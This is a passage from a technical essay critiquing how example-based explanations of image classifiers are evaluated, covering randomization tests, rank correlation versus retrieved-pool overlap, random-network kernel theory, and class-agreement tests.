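The three pixel metrics necessarily fail because they don't use the network. At the other extreme, the gradient-based metrics had average correlations of at most 0.08 in absolute value on every dataset, and logistic regression gave equally low values. The Euclidean versions that Hanawa and colleagues made to repair some of these metrics stayed below 0.2.

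The six metrics based on activations are harder to judge. On CIFAR-10 none of them had a correlation above 0.13, and with the larger network, MobileNetV2, none was above 0.07. All six would have passed if CIFAR-10 had been the only dataset tested. Hanawa and colleagues failed four of them because of correlations above 0.7 on MNIST and Vehicle. In their full results, the all-layer metrics also had correlations above 0.7 on Segment.

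The evidence is stronger for some failures than for others. For the all-layer metrics, the MNIST result applies directly to image classifiers because it comes from a convolutional network, and all three metrics had nearly the same high correlation. The penultimate dot product fails only because of its 0.85 correlation on Vehicle, which has a standard deviation of 0.33 and comes from a network trained on a few hundred rows of measurements. Its highest correlation on images was 0.39. This result is therefore weak evidence that dot products don't reflect what a convolutional network has learned, though there are other good reasons to avoid them, such as their tendency to select the same few images for every query.

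Whether the other two penultimate metrics pass also depends on the cut-off. On Segment, the Euclidean and cosine scores had correlations of 0.62 and 0.60, almost the same as the dot product's 0.61. All six activation metrics would fail with a cut-off of 0.5, but only the all-layer dot product would fail with one of 0.9. Hanawa and colleagues also give a range of −0.088 to 0.088 as consistent with no correlation. If a metric had to stay within that range on every dataset, only the five gradient-based metrics would pass.

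The case that penultimate-layer Euclidean distance and cosine similarity pass the test is stronger for convolutional networks, because their correlations on images were between 0.04 and 0.24. The trained weights clearly have a large effect on these rankings as a whole. Hanawa and colleagues didn't include contributions or SimplEx, so their results don't show how either would do.

### The whole ranking and the images a user sees

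The rank correlation covers every training image, but a user sees only the first few. Suppose a metric ranks five images in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with the trained network and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 with the random one. Two images move by one position and the others don't move, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation is high, but a user who sees only the top image would see a different image with each network.

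With a realistic training set, the correlation and the pool overlap can disagree almost completely. Take 50,000 images and suppose that both networks put the same 50 images first, in the same order, while the orders of the other 49,950 are unrelated. A user who sees a pool of 50 would notice no difference between the networks. The expected correlation is still close to zero, as a rough calculation shows:

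- Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of positions. Its numerator adds up, for every image, the product of the image's distances from the middle position in the two lists.
- The middle position is about 25,000, so each of the 50 shared images adds about 25,000² to the numerator. Together they add about 3.1 × 10¹⁰.
- The other images add almost nothing on average, because their positions in the two lists are unrelated.
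- If the two lists were identical, the total would be about N³/12, or 1.04 × 10¹³.

Dividing the first total by the second gives ρ ≈ 0.003. In general, when two orderings of N images share the first n, this adds about 3n/N to their correlation if n is much smaller than N. Two unrelated orderings of 50,000 images typically have a correlation within about 0.0045 of zero, so a value of 0.003 is indistinguishable from chance.

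Two orderings can also be almost identical while their pools have no images in common. This happens if, for example, the first 50 images swap places with the next 50 and the rest stay where they are. Each of these 100 images moves by only 50 positions in a list of 50,000.

| How the two orderings of 50,000 images compare | Rank correlation | Overlap between pools of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Same first 50, the rest unrelated | 0.003 | 100% |
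| First 50 swapped with the next 50, the rest the same | 0.99999999 | 0% |
| Completely unrelated | About 0 | 0.1% |

The 0.1% in the last row is the overlap expected by chance. Each image in one pool has a 50 in 50,000 chance of being in the other, so two unrelated pools of 50 share 50 × 50/50,000 = 0.05 images on average, which is 0.1% of a pool. About 19 times out of 20 they share none. Even a low overlap is therefore easy to interpret, because an average of one shared image would be twenty times the chance level.

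These cases are extreme, and real rankings are unlikely to match them exactly. Images just outside the pool usually score almost as high as those just inside it, so a metric that preserved the pool would probably preserve some of the order below it. But a milder version of the first case is quite plausible. If the training set contains a near-duplicate of the query, almost any encoder, trained or not, will give the two images similar features, so the near-duplicate will rank near the top. The order of thousands of images that look nothing like the query could still change completely.

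This limits what the low correlations show. Hanawa and colleagues ranked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, so an identical pool of the top 50 would add only about 0.03 to the correlation. Even the first 150 images could be the same in both orderings with ρ still in the range they count as no correlation. The gradient-based metrics therefore pass the test on the whole ranking, but the user could still see the same images with random weights as with trained ones.

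The high correlations also don't directly show how many images the two networks' pools share. For the all-layer Euclidean metric on MNIST, ρ was 0.79 over 5,500 images. If the two networks' scores followed a bivariate normal distribution, their pools of 50 would have fewer than 20 images in common. That is far more than the 0.45 expected by chance, but most of the pool would still have changed. The actual overlap could be higher or lower, because the scores may not follow this distribution.

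The natural remedy is to measure the overlap directly, but no published test seems to do this for explanation by example. Such a test would be especially useful for the method that Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) use in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*. They retrieve a pool of the query's 50 nearest neighbours, find the region of the query that matters most to its classification, and show the user the neighbour that contains the best-matching region. A larger pool would provide more candidates, but they stopped at 50 to limit the computation.

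In this method, the network affects the explanation through the choice of the pool and then the choice of a region. If random weights produced the same pool, the region search might still select a different image from it, so the displayed example alone wouldn't show whether the pool depended on training. Kenny and colleagues tested the regions by covering them, first in the test images and then in the training images, but did not test whether the pool changes when the weights are random.

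Such an experiment would take fairly little compute for a metric based on penultimate activations. A researcher would pass the training images through both the trained network and the random one, retrieve a pool from each for every query, and count the images the two pools share. The comparison would be worth repeating with several random networks, since the overlap might depend on the weights drawn, and with several pool sizes. A method that shows three images needs an overlap figure for the first three, because these could be the same for both networks even if few of the first 50 are.

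### Randomizing only the final layer

Hanawa and colleagues compared the trained network with one whose weights were all random. Adebayo and colleagues used a cascade that first randomizes the final layer alone. For some relevance metrics, the result of that first step is known in advance.

New values for W and b don't change any image's penultimate activations, because the encoder computes these before W and b are used. The distances between images and their ranking therefore stay the same, so the rank correlation is exactly 1 and the pool overlap is 100%, whether the search uses Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the dot product. The same is true of a search over all the hidden layers. SimplEx's mixture also stays the same, because it is fitted to the activations.

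The predictions, however, can change substantially. With ten equally common classes, a random final layer would give the same prediction as the trained one for roughly one image in ten, by chance.

The two-feature example makes this concrete. Its trained weights were (2, 0) for class A and (0, 1.5) for class B. Now swap the weights of the two classes:

| Image | Activations | Distance from q | Prediction before the swap | Prediction after the swap |
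|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | (2, 2) | 0 | A | B |
| a | (3, 1) | 1.41 | A | B |
| b | (2, 2.8) | 0.80 | B | A |

All three predictions change, but b is still the nearest neighbour of q. A user would see b as the explanation for label A before the swap and for label B after it.

COLE uses the final layer's weights, but the swap doesn't change its ranking either. The contributions are still (4, 0) for q, (6, 0) for a and (0, 4.2) for b, so a is still the closest. This seems reasonable, because the swap only exchanges the class names, and the network still groups q with a and separates b from them for the same reasons as before. The swap does change the ranking for gradient cosine, because the query now has the label B while the dataset still labels a as A and b as B. The score for a drops from 0.89 to −0.89 and the score for b rises from −0.99 to 0.99, so b replaces a at the top.

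A less regular change to the final layer also affects COLE. If the weights become (0.5, 1) for class A and (−1, 0.5) for class B, the network assigns all three images to A. The contributions are (1, 2) for q, (1.5, 1) for a and (1, 2.8) for b. The distance from q is 1.12 for a and 0.80 for b, so b becomes the nearest neighbour. This time the prediction for the query stays the same but the retrieved image changes. That is appropriate because the method aims to show how the network weighs the features as well as which label it predicts.

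*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) runs this final-layer version of the test on seven methods that score parts of the input, comparing their scores before and after randomizing the last fully connected layer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.11 for SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, to 0.49 for leaving out one feature at a time, all well below the 1 that a search over penultimate activations must get. These correlations compare orderings of input features rather than training images, so the numbers aren't quite comparable, but in both cases a value of exactly 1 means that the ordering didn't change.

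Euclidean and cosine search on penultimate activations therefore passed Hanawa and colleagues' test only because randomizing the whole network changed the encoder. The new final layer had no effect on the rankings. Adebayo and colleagues suggest judging an explanation method by its invariances, the changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same, and rejecting the method if an invariance conflicts with the task. Searching by activations is invariant to every change in the final layer. That is acceptable if the user wants to know which images the encoder represents in similar ways, but it is a serious defect if the user wants to know why the network chose A over B, because the final layer makes that choice and the search would return the same images for either answer.

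## What a random network retrieves, and what the randomization test can show

The randomization test uses a random network as a baseline because that network has learned nothing. But a random network still tends to map similar images to similar outputs, so its nearest neighbours are far from a random selection of training images. This affects how we should interpret both high and low correlations.

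### Angles in a random layer

In *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, Cho and Saul (2011) study a formula they had published two years earlier. It gives the similarity of two inputs after they pass through an infinitely wide, fully connected layer with random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. The layer adds no constants (biases) and sets negative sums to zero.

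Picture two images x and y as arrows in pixel space, and let t be the angle between them. The formula follows in four steps:

1. The weights of each unit also form an arrow, which points in a random direction. Only the part of it that lies in the plane of x and y affects the unit's response to them.
2. The unit gives a positive output for an image only if this part is within 90° of the image. It does so for both images in a fraction (π − t)/2π of all directions.
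3. The average product of the two outputs is ‖x‖‖y‖(sin t + (π − t) cos t)/2π, if the weights have variance 1.
4. The average squared output is ‖x‖²/2 for x and ‖y‖²/2 for y. Dividing by the square root of their product removes the norms.

*Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), a survey, gives an equivalent form of the result:

output cosine = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/π

The outputs of one random layer can feed another, and the formula then applies again to the new angle. The table shows the results for three pairs of images.

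| Angle between the images | Input cosine | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.927 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.835 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.777 |

The cosines end up closer together, but their order doesn't change, because the slope of the formula, −(π − t) sin t/π, is negative for every angle t between 0° and 180°. A cosine search on the output of this random network therefore returns the same images, in the same order, as a cosine search on the pixels.

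For such a network, the randomization test is equivalent to a comparison with pixel neighbours. The correlation between the trained and random networks' rankings equals the correlation between the trained network's ranking and the pixel ranking, so a researcher could leave out the random network. The test shows whether the trained network ranks images differently from a pixel comparison, which is useful to know, but not whether the ranking depends on the weights.

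Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge work in which random networks provided useful features for classification, and other work in which a network trained on a single image could remove noise from it. They suggest that an explanation that ignores the trained weights may still carry some information about the architecture. In their view, people should use it only where knowing the architecture is enough.

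### Where the formula stops applying

Real layers have finitely many units, so the cosine varies with the weights drawn. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) plots samples from a layer of 1,000 units alongside the theoretical curve. For two images at right angles, a standard approximation puts the standard deviation of the output cosine at about 0.74/√m for m units, which is 0.02 for 1,000 units and 0.18 for 16. A wide random layer will therefore separate similar images from dissimilar ones, but may reorder images whose cosines to the query are nearly equal. The closest candidates often have nearly equal cosines, so the top of the ranking can change while the overall order hardly does.

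In a convolutional layer, each filter covers a small patch, so the formula applies to pairs of patches instead of whole images. With very many random filters, the dot product between two images' feature maps adds up the similarities of patches at the same position. If the network averages each map over all positions, the dot product compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other. A shifted copy of the query then scores almost as high as the query itself, even if few of its pixels match.

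The small convolutional network that Hanawa and colleagues used averages its feature maps in this way before the final layer. A random version of it should retrieve images with a similar mix of local patterns, which may not be the nearest neighbours in pixel space. Comparing a trained convolutional network with a random one therefore tests whether training changes the similarity that the architecture already provides.

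The formula also does not include norms. *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021) splits the similarity that the layer computes into one factor for the norms and one for the angle. Norms don't affect a cosine search, but they can change the order by Euclidean distance or dot product. For example, suppose a query has norm 1, one training image is at 30° from it with norm 1.6, and another is at 60° with norm 0.8. Their squared distances from the query are 0.79 and 0.84 in pixels, but 0.37 and 0.33 after the random layer, so the second image becomes the nearer one. If all images have the same norm, the layer doesn't change the Euclidean order.

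### Distances, and a corrected theorem

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) argued in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* that a random layer shrinks the distance between two images more when the angle between them is small. Images of the same class usually form smaller angles than images of different classes, so if this is true, a random network would pull each class together without any training, which would make the neighbours it retrieves much more impressive.

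Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in the proof. Once they corrected it, the expected squared distance after the layer was

½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖(sin t − t cos t)/π

The original formula had a plus sign instead of the minus sign shown here. The last term grows with the angle, so a random layer shrinks distances more when the angle is large. For images of equal norm, the squared distance falls to 44% of its input value at 30°, 39% at 60° and 34% at 90°. A random layer therefore makes images of different classes relatively harder to separate.

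Gulcu and Güngör also point out that this agrees with the original experiments. In random networks applied to CIFAR-10, the nearest image from another class tended to move closer and the farthest image from the same class tended to move farther away.

The error doesn't affect the theorem about angles, which gives the same formula as above. Giryes and colleagues proved that the formula holds approximately for finite layers if they are wide enough. The required width depends on how complicated the data are, not directly on the number of pixels. For data made up of k-dimensional clusters, it grows with k². They left convolutional filters and pooling to later work.

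They also measured angles in a trained 19-layer ImageNet classifier. They drew 30,000 pairs of images and sorted them into three bands by the angle between their pixels, with boundaries at 45° and 90°. For pairs below 45°, the theory for random weights predicts that angles will shrink to about 66% of their original size after eight layers and 44% after sixteen. The trained network came very close to both figures. Angles that were clearly larger at the input stayed larger at the output.

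Trained and random encoders may therefore share a coarse ordering that comes from the pixels. But the bands are wide, and most random ImageNet pairs would show objects of different classes. The experiment provides little evidence about which images are nearest to a query, the part of the ordering that explanation by example uses.

### A metric can fail without ignoring the weights

If a relevance metric always gives the same scores for the same weights, images and labels, any rank correlation below 1 proves that it depends on the weights or on the predictions they produce. Hanawa and colleagues require a correlation close to zero, so a metric passes only if its rankings differ greatly between the two networks compared. The cosine metric on all hidden layers failed with a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST, even though its ranking clearly changed with the weights.

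Even a correlation of almost exactly 1 doesn't prove that a search is independent of the trained network. An extreme learning machine, for example, keeps the random starting weights of its hidden units and trains only the output weights. If the hidden layer is very wide, a second random draw of its weights gives almost the same cosine ranking as the first, so a search on the activations gets a correlation near 1, just as a search on the pixels does.

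But the activation search accurately describes the features this network bases its decisions on, and it depends on the weights. If every weight from the left half of the image were set to zero, neither the network nor the activation search would use that half, but the pixel search would not change. The test can't distinguish the two searches because it tries only one kind of change to the weights, and for a wide layer that change doesn't affect the angles.

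In this example, the test measures how far training rearranged the images. The encoder learned nothing, so a user who wants to know what the network learned should discount the neighbours. But the neighbours still correctly show which images the network treats alike, even though the metric failed the test.

Training may also rearrange the inputs very little when the raw data already separate the classes. Segment, a table of measurements from Hanawa and colleagues' experiments, seems to be an example. The nearest neighbour by raw measurements had the predicted class for 93% of test inputs, and the correlations for penultimate activations were about 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbour by raw pixels had the predicted class for only 26% of test inputs, and those correlations were close to zero.

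MNIST fits this pattern less well. Its pixel neighbours also matched the predicted class 93% of the time, but the correlations for penultimate activations were well below those on Segment. The architecture could account for the difference. The Segment network was fully connected, so its random version should roughly preserve the order of the inputs, whereas the MNIST network used convolution and pooling. Hanawa and colleagues didn't look for a link between architecture and correlation, and their results can't settle the question because their datasets and architectures varied together too much. Training both kinds of network on MNIST would test this directly.

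Adding the pixel ranking as a third ordering would make a failure easier to interpret. If the trained, random and pixel rankings all agree, the likely reason is that the inputs were already in a suitable order. If the trained and random rankings agree but differ from the pixel ranking, the architecture is the more likely cause. To find out whether a metric ignores the weights, a researcher should change them in a way that must matter, such as cutting the network off from half the image.

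### A metric can pass without explaining anything

Suppose a program adds up the digits of all the network's weights, combines the total with the query's pixels, and seeds a random number generator with the result. It then uses the generator to shuffle the training images and shows the first three. The same network and query always produce the same three images, so the method looks stable to a user, but the images are unrelated to how the network classified the query.

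This method passes the randomization test about as well as any method can. The trained and random networks give different seeds, so their orderings are unrelated. With 5,000 training images, the correlation for one query typically falls within 0.014 of zero, and two pools of 50 share an average of 0.5 images. Measuring pool overlap is a good way to check the images that users see, but it doesn't expose this method either.

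The seeded shuffle even passes the randomization test where a sensible metric fails it. Randomizing only the final layer changes the seed, so the shuffle returns completely different images, while a search on penultimate activations returns exactly the same images as before. A researcher who ranked methods by how much their results changed at this step would rank the shuffle first.

A tiny change to one weight would expose the shuffle, because every prediction would stay the same but the shuffle would select different images. More generally, a good test of dependence on the weights needs to be paired with a second test that changes the weights without changing the network's behaviour.

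Networks that set negative values to zero allow an exact version of this companion test. Doubling the weights and the constant that feed one penultimate unit doubles its activation, and halving its weights in the final layer restores every logit. In the two-feature network from earlier, q has activations (2, 2) and b has (2, 2.8). If we add a training image d with activations (3, 2), the Euclidean distance from q is 0.8 for b and 1 for d, so b is the nearest neighbour. Rescaling the second unit this way changes the activations to (2, 4) for q, (2, 5.6) for b and (3, 4) for d. The distances become 1.6 and 1, so d is now the nearest, although the network classifies every image exactly as before.

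Contributions don't change under this rescaling, because the doubled activation and the halved weight cancel out. A search on activations, however, can return different results even though the network's behaviour is the same. It can also return the same results after a new final layer has completely changed that behaviour.

A more realistic method than the seeded shuffle can also pass the randomization test for the wrong reason. One example is a pixel search restricted to training images with the predicted label, which uses nothing from the network except that label. With ten equally common classes, the random network will give the same label as the trained network for about one query in ten. The search then retrieves the same images for both networks, while for all other queries it retrieves none in common. The average overlap is about 10%, which looks like strong evidence that the retrieved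 images depend on the trained network.

The result is different when whole rankings are compared, with images from the other classes listed after those from the predicted class, again in order of pixel distance. If pixel distance is unrelated to class, the rank correlation averages about 0.67. This falls in the narrow gap between the highest correlation that Hanawa and colleagues passed and the level at which they failed metrics. A simple fix is to give the query the trained network's label in both searches. The overlap is then 100%, and the method fails, as it should.

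The same precaution matters for gradient cosine, which tends to give higher scores to training images that share the query's label. If the test uses the random network's predicted label for the query, part of the drop in correlation will come from the change of label rather than from the gradients.

### Criticisms of the saliency version

Researchers who work on saliency maps have raised several objections to randomization tests. Some apply unchanged to explanation by example, while others need adapting because it ranks training images instead of pixels.

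Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the result of the randomization test depends on the task. Binder and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, credit them with showing that some saliency methods seem to fail because of the task chosen, not because they ignore the weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that the same method could perform very differently when they varied the model and the task. This objection applies fully to the metrics used in nearest-neighbour methods. A failure on one dataset is a failure of that combination of metric, network and data, so we need evidence from more than one kind of task to conclude that the metric itself fails.

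Binder and colleagues object to randomizing from the top down. They kept the layers of a trained VGG-16 network up to layer 12 and randomized the rest. The heat maps still marked the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and still gave little weight to grass and the surface of a lake. They argue that if the remaining trained layers don't respond to part of an image, no layer above them can respond to it either. A faithful map must then show that part as irrelevant both before and after the randomization.

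Large activations also tend to stay important, so they show up in the explanation even when the layers above them are random. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed a unit, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. With random weights, there is at most about a 3% chance that the first group's total contribution is positive but no larger than the second's.

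For explanation by example, this objection applies when only the upper layers are random. After the final layer is randomized, there is reason to expect some correlation from a search on contributions, because features with large activations will often still have large contributions. The factor in gradient cosine that compares activations also stays the same at this step, so a moderate correlation would be the right result for both metrics. The objection doesn't directly affect Hanawa and colleagues' results, because they randomized every layer, which leaves only the similarity that comes from the pixels and the architecture.

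Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cause a related problem. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer in ResNet-34, a network with such connections, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated significantly with the original ones. Since the network's output had changed only partly, its explanations should have changed only partly too. A study of retrieved training images can account for this by reporting how much the predictions changed as well as how much the retrieved images changed.

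Their other main objection is that the test rewards noise. The saliency version often uses a similarity index, SSIM, that depends on how the values in two maps vary together, and maps of pure noise get close to the best possible score on the test. In networks that set negative values to zero, gradients behave rather like noise, which helps gradient-based maps pass.

Binder and colleagues got the opposite ranking from a different kind of test. They covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, in the order suggested by each map, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation, which does badly under randomization, clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. They acknowledge that this test also has drawbacks, because it gives the network unnatural images and the result depends on how the parts are covered. Still, the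 disagreement is a good reason not to choose a method by its randomization score alone.

The objection about noise also applies to rankings of training images. Adding random numbers, seeded by the weights, to a metric's scores would lower the correlation between the two networks' scores. If the noise has the same variance as the scores, the ordinary correlation halves, and the rank correlation falls by roughly the same amount. On MNIST, the all-layer cosine metric would drop from 0.78, a clear failure, to about 0.39, a level that the penultimate dot product also reached. Yet the noise would only have made the metric's explanations worse.

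The near-zero correlations of the gradient-based metrics don't show that these metrics are more faithful than a search on activations. The gradients may reflect what training changed, or they may just vary a great deal between any two sets of weights. Retrieving images with slightly altered weights would help distinguish these possibilities, since a useful metric should return nearly the same images when the network behaves nearly the same.

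A ranking of training images always takes the sign of their scores into account, so the dispute over whether to keep the sign of each pixel's score does not really arise here.

Binder and colleagues suggest using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods. They also suggest leaving out the part of the explanation that randomization couldn't have changed, and randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the strongly activated features first. Bottom-up randomization seems particularly suitable for example-based explanations, because it changes the encoder from the first step and so affects a search on activations right away. They warn that these refinements have to be adapted to each architecture, which makes the test much less general.

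### The defence that the test is only a minimum

Hanawa and colleagues chose minimal requirements so that they wouldn't have to measure faithfulness directly, and they don't claim that a metric that meets them is faithful. Adebayo and colleagues likewise present their tests as checks to run before using a method. They hope the tests will lead to more rigorous evaluation, rather than be taken as a verdict on existing methods.

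This is a good answer to the seeded shuffle, because a test can be useful even if a poor method can pass it. It also answers much of the objection about noise, as long as we don't treat a correlation of 0.02 as better than one of 0.15. Binder and colleagues accept the underlying principle that changing a model's weights should change its predictions and, through them, its explanations.

The defence works less well for false failures. A minimal requirement must be one that every acceptable method meets, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend against using a metric that fails. But not every acceptable metric will achieve a correlation near zero. A search on the activations of a wide random layer, for example, describes that network correctly and still fails. Every acceptable metric does meet a weaker requirement, which is that at least one change to the weights that alters how the network classifies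 images also alters which images the metric retrieves. The all-layer metrics that failed on MNIST can meet this requirement, but a pixel search with no access to the network's output never can.

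## Whether the retrieved images match the predicted class and subclass

The randomization test compares two rankings regardless of what the images show. Another way to compare relevance metrics is to check the labels of the images they retrieve. If a network labels a photograph as a cat, the training image offered as the reason should presumably show a cat too.

### The agreement score

In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane treat the retrieval system as a classifier in its own right. It labels a test image from its k nearest training images, and the agreement score is the share of test images that get the same label from this classifier and from the network. The reasoning is that a search using the right feature weights should reproduce the network's decisions. They set up the comparison in four steps:

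1. Choose a dataset on which an unweighted nearest-neighbour classifier is fairly inaccurate.
2. Train a network that does better on it.
3. Remove every training example that the network misclassifies.
4. Weight the search with information from the network and compute the agreement.

To get a clean test, Kenny and Keane removed every training image whose recorded label differs from the network's prediction (step 3). This changes what the score measures. With one neighbour, it is now the share of test images that the network puts in the same class as their nearest neighbour. When they ran the experiments without this step, agreement fell, but the order of the methods hardly changed.

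For image classifiers, they compared a search on activations with a search on contributions, using one neighbour each time:

| Dataset | Features | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 128 | 0.9517 | 0.9992 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.8107 | 0.9972 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.7832 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-ResNet features | 1,000 | 0.7048 | 0.9838 |

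The last row uses a small network trained on features from Inception-ResNet-v2, a 572-layer network trained on ImageNet. In the row above it, the class found using activations differs from the network's prediction on 2,168 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and the class found using contributions differs on one.

Kenny and Keane say that agreement is separate from whether the retrieved cases make good explanations. Keane and colleagues later drew a stronger conclusion, that the closer match is credible evidence that the method has captured how the network makes decisions.

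### Why contributions agree so well

Part of this agreement is built into COLE, because it weights each image's activations by its predicted class. Two images with different predicted classes get different weights, however similar their activations are.

In the two-feature network from earlier, with weights (2, 0) for class A and (0, 1.5) for class B, an image with activations (2, 2.66) belongs to A and one with (2, 2.67) belongs to B. The activations are 0.01 apart. The contributions are (4, 0) and (0, 4.005), which are 5.66 apart. For an image with activations x right on the boundary, the size of this jump is

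√(x₁²(W₁A − W₁B)² + … + xₙ²(WₙA − WₙB)²)

The jump is zero only if every active feature has the same weight to both classes. The lists of numbers being searched therefore usually jump exactly where the predicted class changes, so the search should often find neighbours from the correct side of the boundary.

The jump doesn't depend on training, because random weights produce one too. The experiments don't include the agreement score for an untrained network, which would be a useful control.

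The COLE experiments include a partial control on tabular data. On four two-class datasets, the network had a single output, so every example's contributions were to that output and the choice of weights couldn't encode the predicted class. The DeepLIFT version of COLE still raised agreement on all four, for example from 0.895 to 0.983 on breast cancer records and from 0.971 to 0.990 on credit defaults, though agreement never reached 1. On the three datasets with more than two classes, where each class had its own output, agreement reached 1.000 every time, once from 0.790.

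Contributions improve the match even without separate weights for each class, but the nearly perfect scores probably come partly from those weights. Kenny and Keane suggest a similar reason for the difference, and conclude that separate outputs may always be the better choice, even for two classes. That conclusion seems premature, because building the predicted class into the search will raise agreement whether or not the examples improve. The datasets also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from each source. A cleaner control would use every training image's contributions to the query's predicted class instead of to the image's own predicted class.

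### The identical class and subclass tests

In the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues, a metric's score is the share of test images for which the top-ranked training image has the label that the network predicted for the test image. With one neighbour, this is almost the same as the agreement score. The main difference is that Hanawa and colleagues kept the training images that the network misclassifies, so a training image's recorded label can differ from the network's prediction for it.

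The identical subclass test is designed to be harder to pass than the class test. Suppose a network trained only to separate animals from vehicles labels a picture of a cat as an animal. Retrieving a frog image would pass the class test, but the subclass test requires a cat. Hanawa and colleagues randomly divided each dataset's original classes between two new classes, trained a model to predict only the new ones, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the query. They used only queries that the model classified correctly, since a wrong prediction rules out a match.

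They used the same datasets and kinds of model as in their randomization test. These are some of the mean scores:

| Metric | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine, penultimate activations | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine, pixels or raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
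| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Gradient cosine comes first on both tests, which is why Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. The influence function does badly because it tends to select images with large norms. The all-layer cosine comes second on the subclass test, although it failed the randomization test.

The averages don't all cover the same models, however. Those for gradient cosine include six logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers, while those for activations cover only the seven neural networks. On these seven networks, the all-layer cosine averages 0.74 on subclasses and gradient cosine 0.72. The recommended metric therefore leads on subclasses only because its average includes the logistic regressions.

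On the class test, a plain cosine search on MobileNetV2's penultimate activations scored 1.00 for CIFAR-10, so using contributions could not improve the score. Kenny and Keane found a large gap between the agreement scores for activations and contributions, but they took their activations from a layer further from the output and, in most cases, from a smaller network. The gap may not appear in an accurate network whose features feed directly into the final layer.

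### How the label enters gradient cosine

Hanawa and colleagues derive the formula for gradient cosine in a linear classifier as follows, with x for the input, z_c for the logit of class c, p_c for its predicted probability and y for the label:

1. The loss is −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log(exp z₁ + … + exp z_C).
2. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_c is p_c, minus 1 if c is the label. This is the residual r_c.
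3. Since z_c = x₁W₁c + … + xₙWₙc, the derivative with respect to the weight Wᵢc is xᵢr_c.
4. The dot product of two images' gradients adds up xᵢr_c x′ᵢr′_c over all features i and classes c. This sum factors into ⟨x, x′⟩⟨r, r′⟩.
5. The norm of each gradient is ‖x‖‖r‖. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

If the classifier also adds a constant to each logit, the result still holds once x has an extra entry that always equals 1.

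The label enters through r, and it guarantees that cos(r, r′) is at least ½ for two images that share a label and at most ½ for two that don't. Let s be the total probability that the classifier gives to all classes except the label. The label's entry in r is −s, and the other entries are non-negative and add up to s, so ‖r‖ is at most s√2. If two images share a label, the product of their label entries is ss′ and the other products can't be negative, so the cosine is at least ½. If the labels differ, both products that involve a label entry are zero or negative, and the remaining entries can raise the cosine to at most ½.

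Whether the weights are trained or random, cos(r, r′) alone never ranks an image with a different label above one with the query's label. The other factor, cos(x, x′), can occasionally reverse this order, but a mean class score of 0.996 is much less impressive given that the formula already uses the labels.

With two classes, the residuals are (−s, s) or (s, −s), so their cosine is 1 for images with the same label and −1 for images with different labels. If no two inputs have a negative cosine, as is true of raw pixel values, gradient cosine ranks the images with the query's label first, in order of cos(x, x′). For a logistic regression, x is the raw input, so this is a pixel search that leaves out the other class.

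The subclass test always uses two classes, so its results for logistic regression show how much this label filter improves the score. On CIFAR-10, pixel cosine scored 0.31 and gradient cosine scored 0.39. On AGNews, a dataset of news articles, the corresponding scores were 0.53 and 0.72. The trained weights affect the gradient cosine scores only by determining the query's label.

In this special case, a changed label can account for the whole result of the randomization test. If a random model gives the query the same label as the trained model, gradient cosine produces the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1), and if it gives the other label, the ranking reverses (a correlation of −1). These correlations average about zero if the two labels are equally likely. Hanawa and colleagues ran their test on datasets with four to ten classes, so their results don't include this exact case.

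In deep networks the full gradient also includes the encoder's weights, which help find the right subclass. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, gradient cosine scored 0.54 on subclasses and penultimate cosine scored 0.32. A label filter can't easily explain this gap, because penultimate cosine already found the right class almost every time when the same kind of network had to separate ten classes. Hanawa and colleagues also conjecture that gradient cosine needs the whole gradient to work well.

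### A retriever that uses only the label

A retriever that shows a random training image labelled with the network's predicted class can help gauge how much the tests demand. For a query classified as a cat, it could show any training image labelled as a cat. The query affects the choice only through the predicted class.

This retriever scores a perfect 1 on the identical class test, slightly better than gradient cosine. Its agreement score is also 1, slightly better than that of contributions.

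A method that ranks all images of the predicted class first, in random order, followed by all the others, also in random order, would pass the randomization test too. With ten equally common classes, the expected correlation between the trained and random networks' rankings is about 0.27 when the networks give the query the same label and about −0.03 when they don't. They agree about one time in ten, so the average is zero, which looks like a perfect result.

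Fixing the query's label in both searches, as suggested earlier for metrics that use the predicted label, doesn't necessarily help. Even with the label fixed, a retriever that draws a new random order each time gets a correlation of only 0.27, close to the 0.24 with which penultimate cosine passed on MNIST.

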